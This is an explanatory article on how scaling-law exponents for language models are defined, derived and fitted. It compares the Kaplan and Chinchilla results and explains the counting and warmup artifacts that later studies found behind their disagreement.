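# Scaling exponents: how the power-law numbers behind AI forecasts are estimated and used

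## What a scaling exponent measures, and how to tell the kinds apart

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of data it was trained on and the computation used to train it. For language models the formula is usually a power law, and the power is called the scaling exponent. Researchers fit the formula to small and medium training runs, then use it to predict how well a larger model will perform or to decide how to split a computing budget between a bigger model and more data. These two uses need different exponents, and several quite different numbers are called scaling exponents.

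### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts it to give the actual next token a higher probability. The loss, L, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all tokens and measured in nats. A model with a loss of 3 nats gives the right token a probability of about 5% on (geometric) average, and one with a loss of 2 nats gives it about 14%. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, for which giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of 10.8 nats.

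Three quantities drive the loss down. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens the model trains on. C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. To a good approximation,

C ≈ 6ND.

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. Running a token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. EleutherAI's *transformer math* gives the same split, 2ND forward and 4ND backward, for N parameters and D tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the total is about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

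The 6ND rule leaves out some of the computation, notably the part that depends on how much text the model processes at once. This seems to matter little at ordinary scales. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), which introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, compared 6ND with a fuller count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and found that the two never differed by more than about 10%.

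Kaplan and colleagues count only non-embedding parameters in N, which leaves out the tables that turn tokens into vectors, while Hoffmann and colleagues count all parameters. D must include repeated tokens for 6ND to give the right compute, so Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to working out the training compute of published models, multiplies by the number of passes over the data.

### A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes

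A power law is a relation of the form y = k·x^p. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log k + p·log x,

which is a straight line with slope p when both axes are logarithmic. Multiplying x by some factor always multiplies y by the same factor, wherever on the line one starts. Loss falls as resources grow, so the slope is negative, but most papers quote the exponent as a positive number and put the minus sign in the formula.

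Kaplan and colleagues found that, for models with ample data and enough training, loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95, a cut of about 5%. With their fitted constant, the loss is about 2.50 nats for a model with 500 million parameters and about 2.38 for one with a billion. The next doubling also cuts the loss by about 5%, but the drop in nats is smaller because the loss is already lower. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 0.84.

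A single exponent describes only the middle stretch of the line, and only for the family of models it was measured on. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes a plateau at the small-data end, where the model does little better than its best guess, and another at the large-data end, where only unavoidable error remains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) similarly qualifies the word "law" by describing the regularity as useful as long as the architecture, data mixture, optimizer, tokenizer and evaluation stay comparable from run to run.

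### Two formulas for the loss

Kaplan and colleagues use a pure power law:

L = (X_c/X)^α.

Here X is the scarce resource (N, D or C), and α is its exponent. The constant X_c is the amount of the resource at which the formula gives a loss of 1 nat. Its value depends on the tokenizer, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to it. Their exponents are 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for efficiently allocated compute. Each holds only while the other resources are plentiful.

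Text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader, because many sentences could continue in several ways. A pure power law therefore cannot hold indefinitely, since it sends the loss toward zero as X grows. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their trends must eventually level off, although they saw no sign of it in their runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues put the levelling-off into the formula:

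L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and the dataset become. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, because even a perfectly trained model of that size falls short of the ideal predictor. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens for a limited number of steps. A and B set how large the two terms are, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. L − E is the reducible loss, the part that scaling can remove.

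The split into a floor and a remainder has a firm basis in information theory. A model's loss equals the entropy of the text (how unpredictable the next token is to an ideal predictor) plus a gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains. The fitted value of the floor, E, is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) treats it as a constant that estimates the entropy only under assumptions about what happens with infinite data and compute. Fits to much the same runs can also give different values. Hoffmann and colleagues got E = 1.69, while Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, got 1.82 after reconstructing 240 of those runs from a published plot and correcting a fault in the original fitting.

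When the formula includes a floor, its exponent describes only the reducible loss, the part above the floor, and only that part follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. A larger exponent therefore doesn't always mean a larger drop in total loss. At 500 million parameters and unlimited data, doubling the parameters lowers the total loss by about 4% under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and 5% under Kaplan and colleagues', even though Hoffmann and colleagues' α of 0.34 is more than four times Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076. At Chinchilla's size (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens), the parameter term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is about 0.09 nats out of a total of 1.92. Doubling the parameters removes a fifth of that term, which is less than 1% of the total.

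### From α and β to the other exponents

Suppose the budget C is fixed and the aim is the lowest loss. A run that achieves this is compute-optimal. More parameters mean fewer tokens, because 6ND has to equal C, so D = C/(6N). Putting that into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β.

The parameter term falls as N grows and the data term rises. The lowest loss is where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Differentiating, multiplying through by N and writing D back in gives

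α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

The left side is how much loss falls per percent added to N, and the right side is how much it rises per matching percent taken from D. If the left side were larger, moving compute from tokens to parameters would lower the loss. Zhao and Ren show that exactly one split makes the two sides equal and that this split minimizes loss.

To find how the best N depends on the budget, replace D with C/(6N) once more and collect the powers of N:

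N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(C/6)^β.

Taking the root of order α+β, and writing G for (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), gives the best model size. Dividing C/6 by it gives the best token count:

N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)),

D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)).

These powers are the allocation exponents, a = β/(α+β) for parameters and b = α/(α+β) for tokens. They add up to 1, as they must when N times D is proportional to C.

The last step is to put the best N and D back into the loss. The parameter term A/N^α shrinks as C^(−aα) and the data term B/D^β as C^(−bβ). Both products equal αβ/(α+β), so the two terms shrink at the same rate and

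L_opt − E ∝ C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β).

This γ is the compute exponent. It is always smaller than both α and β, because extra compute has to be split between more parameters and more tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues' fit has α = 0.339 and β = 0.285 before rounding, which gives a = 0.46, b = 0.54 and γ = 0.155. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues has α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which gives a = 0.51, b = 0.49 and γ = 0.178.

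The data exponent β is the numerator in the formula for model size because of the balance condition. At the optimum, the two terms stay in a fixed ratio at every budget, so they have to shrink by the same factor as the budget grows. If α and β are equal, doubling N shrinks the parameter term by the same factor as doubling D shrinks the data term. N and D therefore have to grow by the same factor, and each grows as the square root of compute. With 100 times the compute, the optimal model is 10 times larger and is trained on 10 times as many tokens. When the exponents differ, the resource with the smaller one has to grow faster because doubling it shrinks its term by less, so D grows faster than N if β is smaller than α.

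When α = β, the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as the budget grows, and A and B determine that ratio. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. In their position paper *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) hypothesize that general features of today's models fix the exponents for both parameters and tokens at about 1/3. The exponents would then be about 1/6 for compute and 1/2 for allocation, leaving only the constants to improve. The published estimates of β for the Chinchilla runs, 0.28 and 0.37, fall on either side of 1/3.

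The same algebra can be reversed to check published numbers. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) calculates the loss exponents from the others, using α = γ/a and β = γ/b. Kaplan and colleagues' figures are inconsistent with these formulas. They recommend a = 0.73 and b = 0.27, but their loss exponents of 0.076 and 0.095 would give a = 0.56. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes an apparent contradiction between their finding that loss falls faster with data and their advice to grow the model faster than the data. The formula does predict that the model should grow faster, because parameters have the weaker exponent, but it predicts a smaller gap between a and b than Kaplan and colleagues recommend. The gap differs because the numbers come from different experiments. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 by training on limited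 subsets of the data until the loss stopped falling, and derived the split of compute from a separate formula that uses training steps and batch size instead of D.

### The kinds side by side

The values below all belong to the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, so they are consistent with one another.

| Kind | Symbol | Question | Typical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss against parameters | α | How fast does the parameter term of the loss shrink as the model grows? | 0.35 |
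| Loss against tokens | β | How fast does the data term of the loss shrink as training data grow? | 0.37 |
| Loss against compute | γ | How fast does reducible loss shrink as a well-split budget grows? | 0.18 |
| Allocation | a (with b = 1 − a) | How fast should model size grow with the budget? | 0.51 |

A reader may see 0.05, 0.15, 0.34 or 0.5 called "the scaling exponent" of language models, and all four are defensible. The first is Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent, fitted without a floor: ten times the compute multiplies the whole loss by 0.89. The second is the compute exponent that follows from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, where ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by about 0.7. The third is their α, where ten times the parameters multiplies one term of the loss by 0.46. The fourth is an allocation exponent, a. With ten times the compute, the model should be about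 3.2 times larger, but a does not measure how much better that model will be. It would be 0.5 whether α and β were both 0.1 or both 0.5, although reducible loss would fall with compute at an exponent of 0.05 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

The axes of a plot identify the kind of exponent more reliably than its symbol does. Kaplan and colleagues write α with a subscript for every loss exponent, while Zhao uses a bare α whether the resource is model size, data or compute. If the vertical axis shows model size or token count, the slope is an allocation exponent, and a higher one is neither better nor worse. If the vertical axis shows loss, the horizontal axis identifies the resource, and the reader still has to check whether a floor was subtracted from the loss first.

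A compute exponent also depends on how efficiently the training runs used compute. Kaplan and colleagues report an exponent of 0.057 for runs at a fixed batch size, and 0.050 after adjusting for the batch size that would have used the least compute. They recommend the second for predictions. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) compare the 0.057, which was fitted to total loss, with a Chinchilla value of 0.178, which was fitted to reducible loss.

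## How the exponents are estimated from training runs

Researchers estimate every scaling exponent in roughly the same way. They train many models small enough to afford, record the loss of each, choose a formula, and search for the constants that best fit the recorded losses. Choices such as which runs to include and when to stop the search can move an exponent by far more than its published error bar.

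### Kaplan and colleagues: one scarce resource at a time

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, which contains about 23 billion tokens from 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. In most runs, they trained for 250,000 steps on batches of about 524,000 tokens, and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) rose briefly and then declined to zero along a cosine curve.

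"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated each loss exponent from a separate set of runs in which only one resource was scarce. The parameter exponent, 0.076, came from models of many sizes trained on the full dataset until the loss had nearly stopped falling. The data exponent, 0.095, came from a single model of about 700 million parameters trained on subsets of the data. Fitting one formula to model size and data together, on runs that varied both, gave a data exponent of 0.103.

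For compute, they compared the training curves of all their models and took the lowest loss reached with each amount of compute, C. As C increased, that loss fell with an exponent of 0.057, and the size of the model that reached it grew as C^0.88. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) takes the 0.88 from one of their plots.

They then corrected both numbers for batch size. Up to a critical batch size, a bigger batch makes each training step more useful almost in proportion to its cost. Beyond it, most of the extra compute is wasted. The critical size rises as the loss falls, and their fit puts it at about 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8 tokens. The least compute that could have reached the same loss is

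C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit),

where B is the batch size used and B_crit the critical one. At a loss of 4 nats, B_crit is about 270,000 tokens, half the batch they used, so a run could have reached that loss with about a third of the compute. At 2.5 nats, B_crit is about 2.5 million tokens and the possible saving is only 17%.

The correction therefore shifts the small, high-loss runs far to the left on the compute axis and barely moves the large ones. The same losses and model sizes now span a wider range of compute, so both slopes become shallower. The compute exponent drops from 0.057 to 0.050, and the allocation exponent for parameters drops from 0.88 to 0.73, so the exponent for tokens is 0.27. With ten times the compute budget, the model should be 5.4 times larger and train on 1.9 times as many tokens. As a check, Kaplan and colleagues derived the parameter exponent from their formula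 for loss in terms of model size and training steps, and got 0.71.

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their exponents cannot all hold indefinitely. If tokens grow with compute C only as C^0.27, the data law implies that the loss can fall no faster than about C^−0.03, yet the compute law predicts that it falls as C^−0.05. The two lines cross at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, though they warned that small changes in the exponents could move the crossing by a factor of ten either way.

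### The envelope of training curves

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their data came from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news and code. They estimated the allocation exponent in three ways, which later papers call Approaches 1, 2 and 3.

Approach 1 resembles the compute measurement by Kaplan and colleagues, but with learning-rate schedules of several lengths:

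1. Train each model size four times, with schedules whose lengths span a factor of 16.
2. Smooth each training curve and interpolate it, so that every run has a loss at every amount of compute it passed through.
3. At 1,500 values of compute, find the run with the lowest loss and note its model size and the tokens it had seen.
4. Fit one power law to the winning sizes and another to the winning token counts.

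The result was a = 0.50, with an 80% interval of 0.488 to 0.502. Every lowest-loss point came from the last 15% of its run. A model does best when its learning rate has nearly finished declining, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that a schedule more than 25% longer than the run noticeably worsens the final loss, so each model size needed several schedules. Neighboring points on the envelope often come from the same run, though, so 1,500 of them provide much less information than 1,500 separate experiments would.

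### Parabolas fitted to IsoFLOP curves

Approach 2 uses only the final loss of each run. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each one they trained models of different sizes, giving each model as many tokens as the budget allowed. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, the losses at each budget form a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest have seen too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best size for that budget, and fitted a power law through the nine best sizes. This gave a = 0.49, with an interval of 0.462 to 0.534. Versions of the experiment with only four budgets each gave 0.50 on a web-text dataset called C4 and 0.53 on computer code.

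The method is popular because it only requires fitting parabolas and a straight line. But in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed by simulation that it has a flaw even with noise-free data. The flaw arises because the method fits a parabola to a valley that isn't one. The valley's left wall rises at a rate set by α and its right wall at a rate set by β. When α and β are equal, the valley is symmetric and the parabola's lowest point matches the true minimum. Otherwise, the lowest point shifts toward the shallower wall.

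The size of this shift depends on α, β and the spacing of the sampled models but not on the budget, so it changes every estimated best size by the same factor. This leaves the exponent correct but makes the intercept wrong. For α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, Czech and colleagues found that the method underestimates the best token count by 0.3% if the sampled sizes run from half to twice the optimum, and by 5.1% if they run from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum. When α is three times β, the errors are 1.7% and 23%.

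Off-center sampling can cause more serious errors. Researchers must guess where the minimum lies before choosing which sizes to train. If the guess is off by the same factor at every budget, again only the intercept is wrong. If that factor changes as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too, and the error increases the further one extrapolates. Czech and colleagues see signs of such drift in the published curves for Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models. The minimum is hard to locate in any case because the curve is so flat around it. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only about 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

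To estimate the cost in practice, Czech and colleagues digitized the Llama 3 points from Meta's published figure. Their parabolas reproduced Meta's reported token exponent of 0.537. They then extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the budget of the largest Llama 3 model. The optimal number of tokens was about 60% higher under the parabolas than under a direct fit of the loss formula to the same points. If the direct fit is right, following the parabolas wastes 6.5% of that budget, or about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million).

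The 6.5% figure is uncertain because the baseline is itself an extrapolation and nobody trained the alternative model. Most of the estimated waste seems to come from the particular runs in Meta's experiment rather than from unequal exponents. Llama 3's α and β are nearly equal, and the waste was only 0.2% in a simulation with its exponents and strongly drifting samples. When Czech and colleagues removed points too far to one side of the minimum, along with budgets whose loss curves were nearly flat, the two methods nearly agreed. The same filters cut the estimated waste on the Chinchilla data from 37.9% to 12.5%.

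The other remedy is to drop the parabolas and fit the loss formula directly. Czech and colleagues recommend searching over only α and β instead of all five constants. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds their best values exactly. In 9,216 simulated experiments with noise, drifting samples and very unequal exponents, the worst error in a was 716% for parabolas, 44% for a careful five-constant fit and 34% for the two-number search. These conditions were deliberately bad, but even with equal exponents and perfect centering, the parabola estimates had about eight times the variance of the direct fits.

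The asymmetry matters more for some kinds of data than for others. Czech and colleagues collected published β/α ratios ranging from 0.55, for a sparse model of images and text, to 3.37, for a protein model. For web text, the ratios lie between 0.82 and 1.43, except for the 2.70 implied by Kaplan and colleagues' allocation. Unequal exponents therefore probably cause only a small slide for ordinary language models, and the placement of the samples deserves more attention.

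### Fitting the whole formula at once

Approach 3 fits all five constants of the loss formula (E, A, B, α and β) to the final losses of all the runs. For each run, Hoffmann and colleagues took the difference z between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. They minimized the Huber loss of these differences, which is z²/2 when |z| is at most δ and δ(|z| − δ/2) when it is larger. Large misses therefore count in proportion to their size rather than its square, which keeps a few odd runs from dominating the fit. With δ = 0.001, a miss of more than about 0.1% counts as large.

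No formula gives the best five constants directly. Hoffmann and colleagues used L-BFGS, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a starting guess to reduce the error, and ran it from a grid of 4,500 guesses in case some led to a poor local minimum. The best fit gave a = 0.46, lower than the other two approaches gave, with a very narrow interval of 0.454 to 0.455. They attributed the lower value to curvature, meaning that the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at large budgets, and to the Huber loss giving less weight to the small runs, which fitted worse.

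Besiroglu and colleagues found a more mundane cause. DeepMind had not released the losses, but a figure in the paper showed each run as a colored dot. They read model size and compute from the dot's position and estimated loss to within about 0.01 from its color. They recovered 245 runs and dropped five that used extremely little data for their model size. Refitting the same formula to the other 240 raised β from 0.285 to 0.366 and E from 1.69 to 1.82, which made the exponent a consistent with Approaches 1 and 2.

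The original authors confirmed that they had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it, and that the smaller scale made the optimizer stop before it reached the minimum. The same error explains the narrow interval. They had calculated it by refitting the formula to many random samples of the runs and measuring how much the fitted constants varied. Because each refit stopped early, the constants stayed close to their starting values and hardly varied between samples.

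Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80% interval for the exponent *a* that was about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times the published width. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published width would take 50² = 2,500 times their 240 runs, or about 600,000. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a separate extraction from the same paper's figures, which gave an interval 0.045 wide and a central value of about 0.50.

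Rounding made the published formula worse still. The paper prints β as 0.28, while a comment in its source file has 0.2849. At D = 10^11 tokens, the rounding multiplies the data term by

(10^11)^(0.2849 − 0.28) = 10^0.054 ≈ 1.13.

With B = 410.7, the term rises from 0.30 to 0.34 nats. An error of 0.04 nats is large for a formula meant to predict losses to within about 1%, and anyone who uses the paper's two-digit exponents will make the same error.

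The uncorrected fit was also inconsistent with Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that this fit implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. The optimal ratio rises with the budget, because tokens grow faster than parameters in that fit. At 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly Chinchilla's budget, the uncorrected fit with unrounded values gives an optimum of about 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit gives about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's design.

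*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) identified another problem in the source data, but it barely affects the corrected exponents. The listed model sizes differ by up to 15.2% from what the listed architectures imply. Refitting with either set of sizes left all five constants much the same and the best ratio of tokens to parameters near 20. Multiplying every size by a constant mostly changes A. Adding a constant to every size matters more, because it changes small models' sizes proportionally more than large ones'. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters in either direction moved α between 0.20 and 0.48.

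Even a properly converged fit can leave the constants poorly determined. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) ran Approach 3 on four published datasets, including those for Chinchilla and Llama 3, then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well. Extrapolated to as much as 300 times the largest training run, these fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Imperfect optimization explains only part of that spread, since two fits to synthetic data still differed by a factor of 75 when both were within 1% of the best achievable score.

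The choice of runs can reduce or worsen this ambiguity. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, D is always 20N, and both shrinking terms become powers of N. Researchers can then measure how fast the total falls, but they have little basis for dividing the fall between parameters and data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) recommends IsoFLOP curves as a check because the ratio of tokens to parameters varies along each curve.

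The formula itself may also be slightly wrong. *Skaling* (2026) combines the parameter and data terms differently and tests the new formula by predicting 112 expensive runs from cheaper ones. Its average error was 0.6%, about a quarter of the error of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Readers often can't tell how much any of this affects a particular exponent, because over half of the scaling-law papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) leave out crucial details of how they fitted their power laws, or don't describe the fitting at all.

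### The test: Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction at a scale far beyond the runs they had fitted. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. For the same amount of compute, the three approaches gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose the top of that range and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

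Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, scoring 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 65.1% against 54.4% on BIG-bench, a collection of 62 varied tasks. It also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a large benchmark, but Hoffmann and colleagues give that result less weight because Chinchilla's training data was four times as large and so more likely to include the test passages. Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer, so the new split may not account for all of the gain.

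The result is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget. It is much weaker evidence about the exponent, which describes how the best model size changes with the budget, because both models were trained with the same budget. DeepMind also did not train the 40-billion-parameter model that its parametric fit favored.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two recommendations directly in a smaller experiment. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan and colleagues' rule gave a model size of 4.68 billion parameters, and Approach 1 gave 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. Pearce and Song attribute much of the gap between the exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 to the fact that Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of the count, combined with the small scale of their experiments.

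## Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed, and how to compare two estimates

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for most runs and read the losses for smaller budgets partway through, while the learning rate was still high. Hoffmann and colleagues thought these mid-run losses understated what short training can achieve, and that this biased the compute allocation toward larger models.

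### Correcting one factor at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result, then corrected the setup step by step. In all, they did over 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They used two datasets, OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan and colleagues' data, and RefinedWeb, which resembles the web pages that made up about half of Hoffmann and colleagues' data. The table gives the allocation exponent a after each step.

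| Setup | a on RefinedWeb | a on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' setup | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also matching the decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tuning the optimizer, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The first row should be compared with 0.88, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured before correcting for batch size.

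An error changes the exponent only if its effect varies with the budget. If every estimate of the best model size were 20% too low, the line would move down but keep its slope. The errors here all affect small models most.

The last layer of a language model turns an internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of both the parameter count and the compute. It grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the model grows much faster, so leaving it out removes 94% of the parameters of the smallest model in the experiment but only 8% of the largest. Between those two models, size grows by a factor of 174 with the last layer included and about 2,500 without it. Leaving out the layer widens the range of compute by the same proportion, because compute is calculated as 6ND, where N is the parameter count.

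When the undercount inflates the growth in model size and compute by the same factor, it pushes a slope below 1 toward 1. Suppose the best model size really grows tenfold when compute grows a hundredfold, a slope of 0.5. If the undercount multiplies both growth factors by ten, size appears to grow a hundredfold and compute a thousandfold, so the slope becomes 0.67. The undercount also makes small models appear to use less compute than they do, so they appear to be the best choice too often at small compute budgets.

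Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs to its peak. Kaplan and colleagues' warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, as long as an entire ideal run at many small compute budgets. Small models therefore had to train on more tokens than they should have needed. This made the best token count too high at small budgets, so it grew slowly as budgets increased, while the best model size grew quickly. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it has parameters.

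The batch size had a similar effect. At about 524,000 tokens per step, training a model with 5 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 190 steps, which is probably too few to train it well. The tuned batch sizes ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. Small batches also required a higher value of β2, an optimizer setting unrelated to the data exponent β, because their gradients are noisier and need to be averaged over more steps.

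Matching the decay to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, moved the exponent by only 0.03. The final runs used a constant learning rate and still gave 0.497, so decay cannot be essential to the Chinchilla result. Decay lowers the loss, by more at larger budgets, but hardly changes which model size is best. The hypothesis was partly right if "schedule" includes the warmup, which accounts for a drop of 0.10 in the exponent. Porian and colleagues think Hoffmann and colleagues meant the decay, because the demonstration by Hoffmann and colleagues varied only the decay.

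How much each correction changes the exponent depends on the order of the corrections. With the tuned optimizer settings but the old count and the old warmup, the exponent was 0.717. This explains the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues published. Their calculated correction for batch size had roughly the same effect as tuning, but it left the other two errors in place.

The final RefinedWeb law predicts a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's at Chinchilla's compute budget, which is about 23,000 times the largest budget used in the fit. Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which might favor that ratio. They consider a large effect unlikely because, at small scales, the untuned settings had favored runs with more tokens per parameter, which at least had enough training steps.

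### Recovering the gap from the parameter count

Pearce and Song took a different route, mostly algebra. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, which uses total parameters, and asked what someone would measure by counting only non-embedding parameters in small models. Embedding tables grow with a model's width and the rest grows roughly with its cube, so

N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3),

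where N is the non-embedding count and ω is about 47,500 for the Chinchilla family. The two parts are equal at about 10 million non-embedding parameters.

With this substitution, the best non-embedding size no longer follows a power law in compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, the local slope is about 0.76 for the smallest models and rises to almost 1 near 2 million non-embedding parameters. It then falls to 0.54 at a billion and approaches 0.51 beyond that. Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models across Kaplan and colleagues' size range and fitted one line to the best of them. That line's slope was 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with the original ones.

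The simulation extrapolates the loss formula to models with as few as about 440,000 total parameters, roughly a hundredth of the size of the smallest Chinchilla model. Pearce and Song therefore also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The same runs gave a = 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 with embeddings excluded. Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' single cosine schedule per model to several, as Hoffmann and colleagues used, raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas the schedule hypothesis predicts a fall.

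*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found the same split in two-layer models that read only 100 tokens at a time. With the same training schedule, the exponents for parameters and tokens were nearly equal when embeddings were counted, but 0.74 and 0.39 when they were not. The second pair should add up to 1 but adds up to 1.13, so the 0.74 is only approximate.

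The two 2024 papers agree that how parameters are counted is the largest single cause, that learning-rate decay has little effect on the exponent, and that learning rates need tuning for each model size. They disagree about how much the counting explains. In Pearce and Song's analysis, it explains the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.73, and slightly more. In Porian and colleagues' step-by-step experiment, it accounts for 0.13 of a total fall of 0.34. Pearce and Song were trying to explain an exponent of 0.73, and Porian and colleagues one of 0.88, but these different targets don't fully explain the disagreement. The long warmup also inflates the 0.73, whereas Pearce and Song's account already attributes the whole gap to counting.

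Pearce and Song also did not examine warmup or batch size, and their trained models used about a thousandth of the compute in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. Porian and colleagues worked at Kaplan and colleagues' scale. Hoffmann and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, where all of these errors should fade. Still, the evidence from both papers points to an exponent near 0.5 and to 0.73 as an artifact of how Kaplan and colleagues measured small models.

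### The second gap: loss against compute

The two studies' compute exponents also seem to disagree. Kaplan and colleagues' uncorrected fit gives 0.057, while the two fits to the Chinchilla runs give 0.155 and 0.178. Most of this gap arises because the Chinchilla fits include a floor, the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and Kaplan and colleagues' fit does not.

Raising a well-split budget by 1% lowers the reducible loss by about γ percent, but the reducible loss is only a fraction (L − E)/L of the total. On logarithmic axes, total loss therefore falls with a slope of

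γ·(L − E)/L.

With γ = 0.178 and E = 1.82, the slope is about 0.07 at a loss of 3 nats, 0.05 at 2.5 and 0.016 at 2. A pure power law fitted to such a curve gives an average of the slopes over the range the runs cover. The slope is 0.057 at a loss of about 2.7 nats, which is typical for models of the size Kaplan and colleagues trained, although their tokenizer and data differ from Chinchilla's.

In the reverse calculation, the estimate of γ depends strongly on the assumed floor. If total loss falls with a slope of 0.05 at 2.5 nats, γ is 0.08 for a floor of 1 nat, 0.15 for 1.69 nats and 0.18 for 1.82 nats.

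Pearce and Song repeated their simulation for loss, fitting a pure power law at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues used and counting compute as they did. The two sets of Chinchilla constants gave exponents of 0.066 and 0.069. That closes most of the gap, though both values are somewhat above 0.057. The simulation also suggests why Kaplan and colleagues saw no need for a floor. Leaving out embeddings shifts the small runs to the left, which straightens a curve that would otherwise bend.

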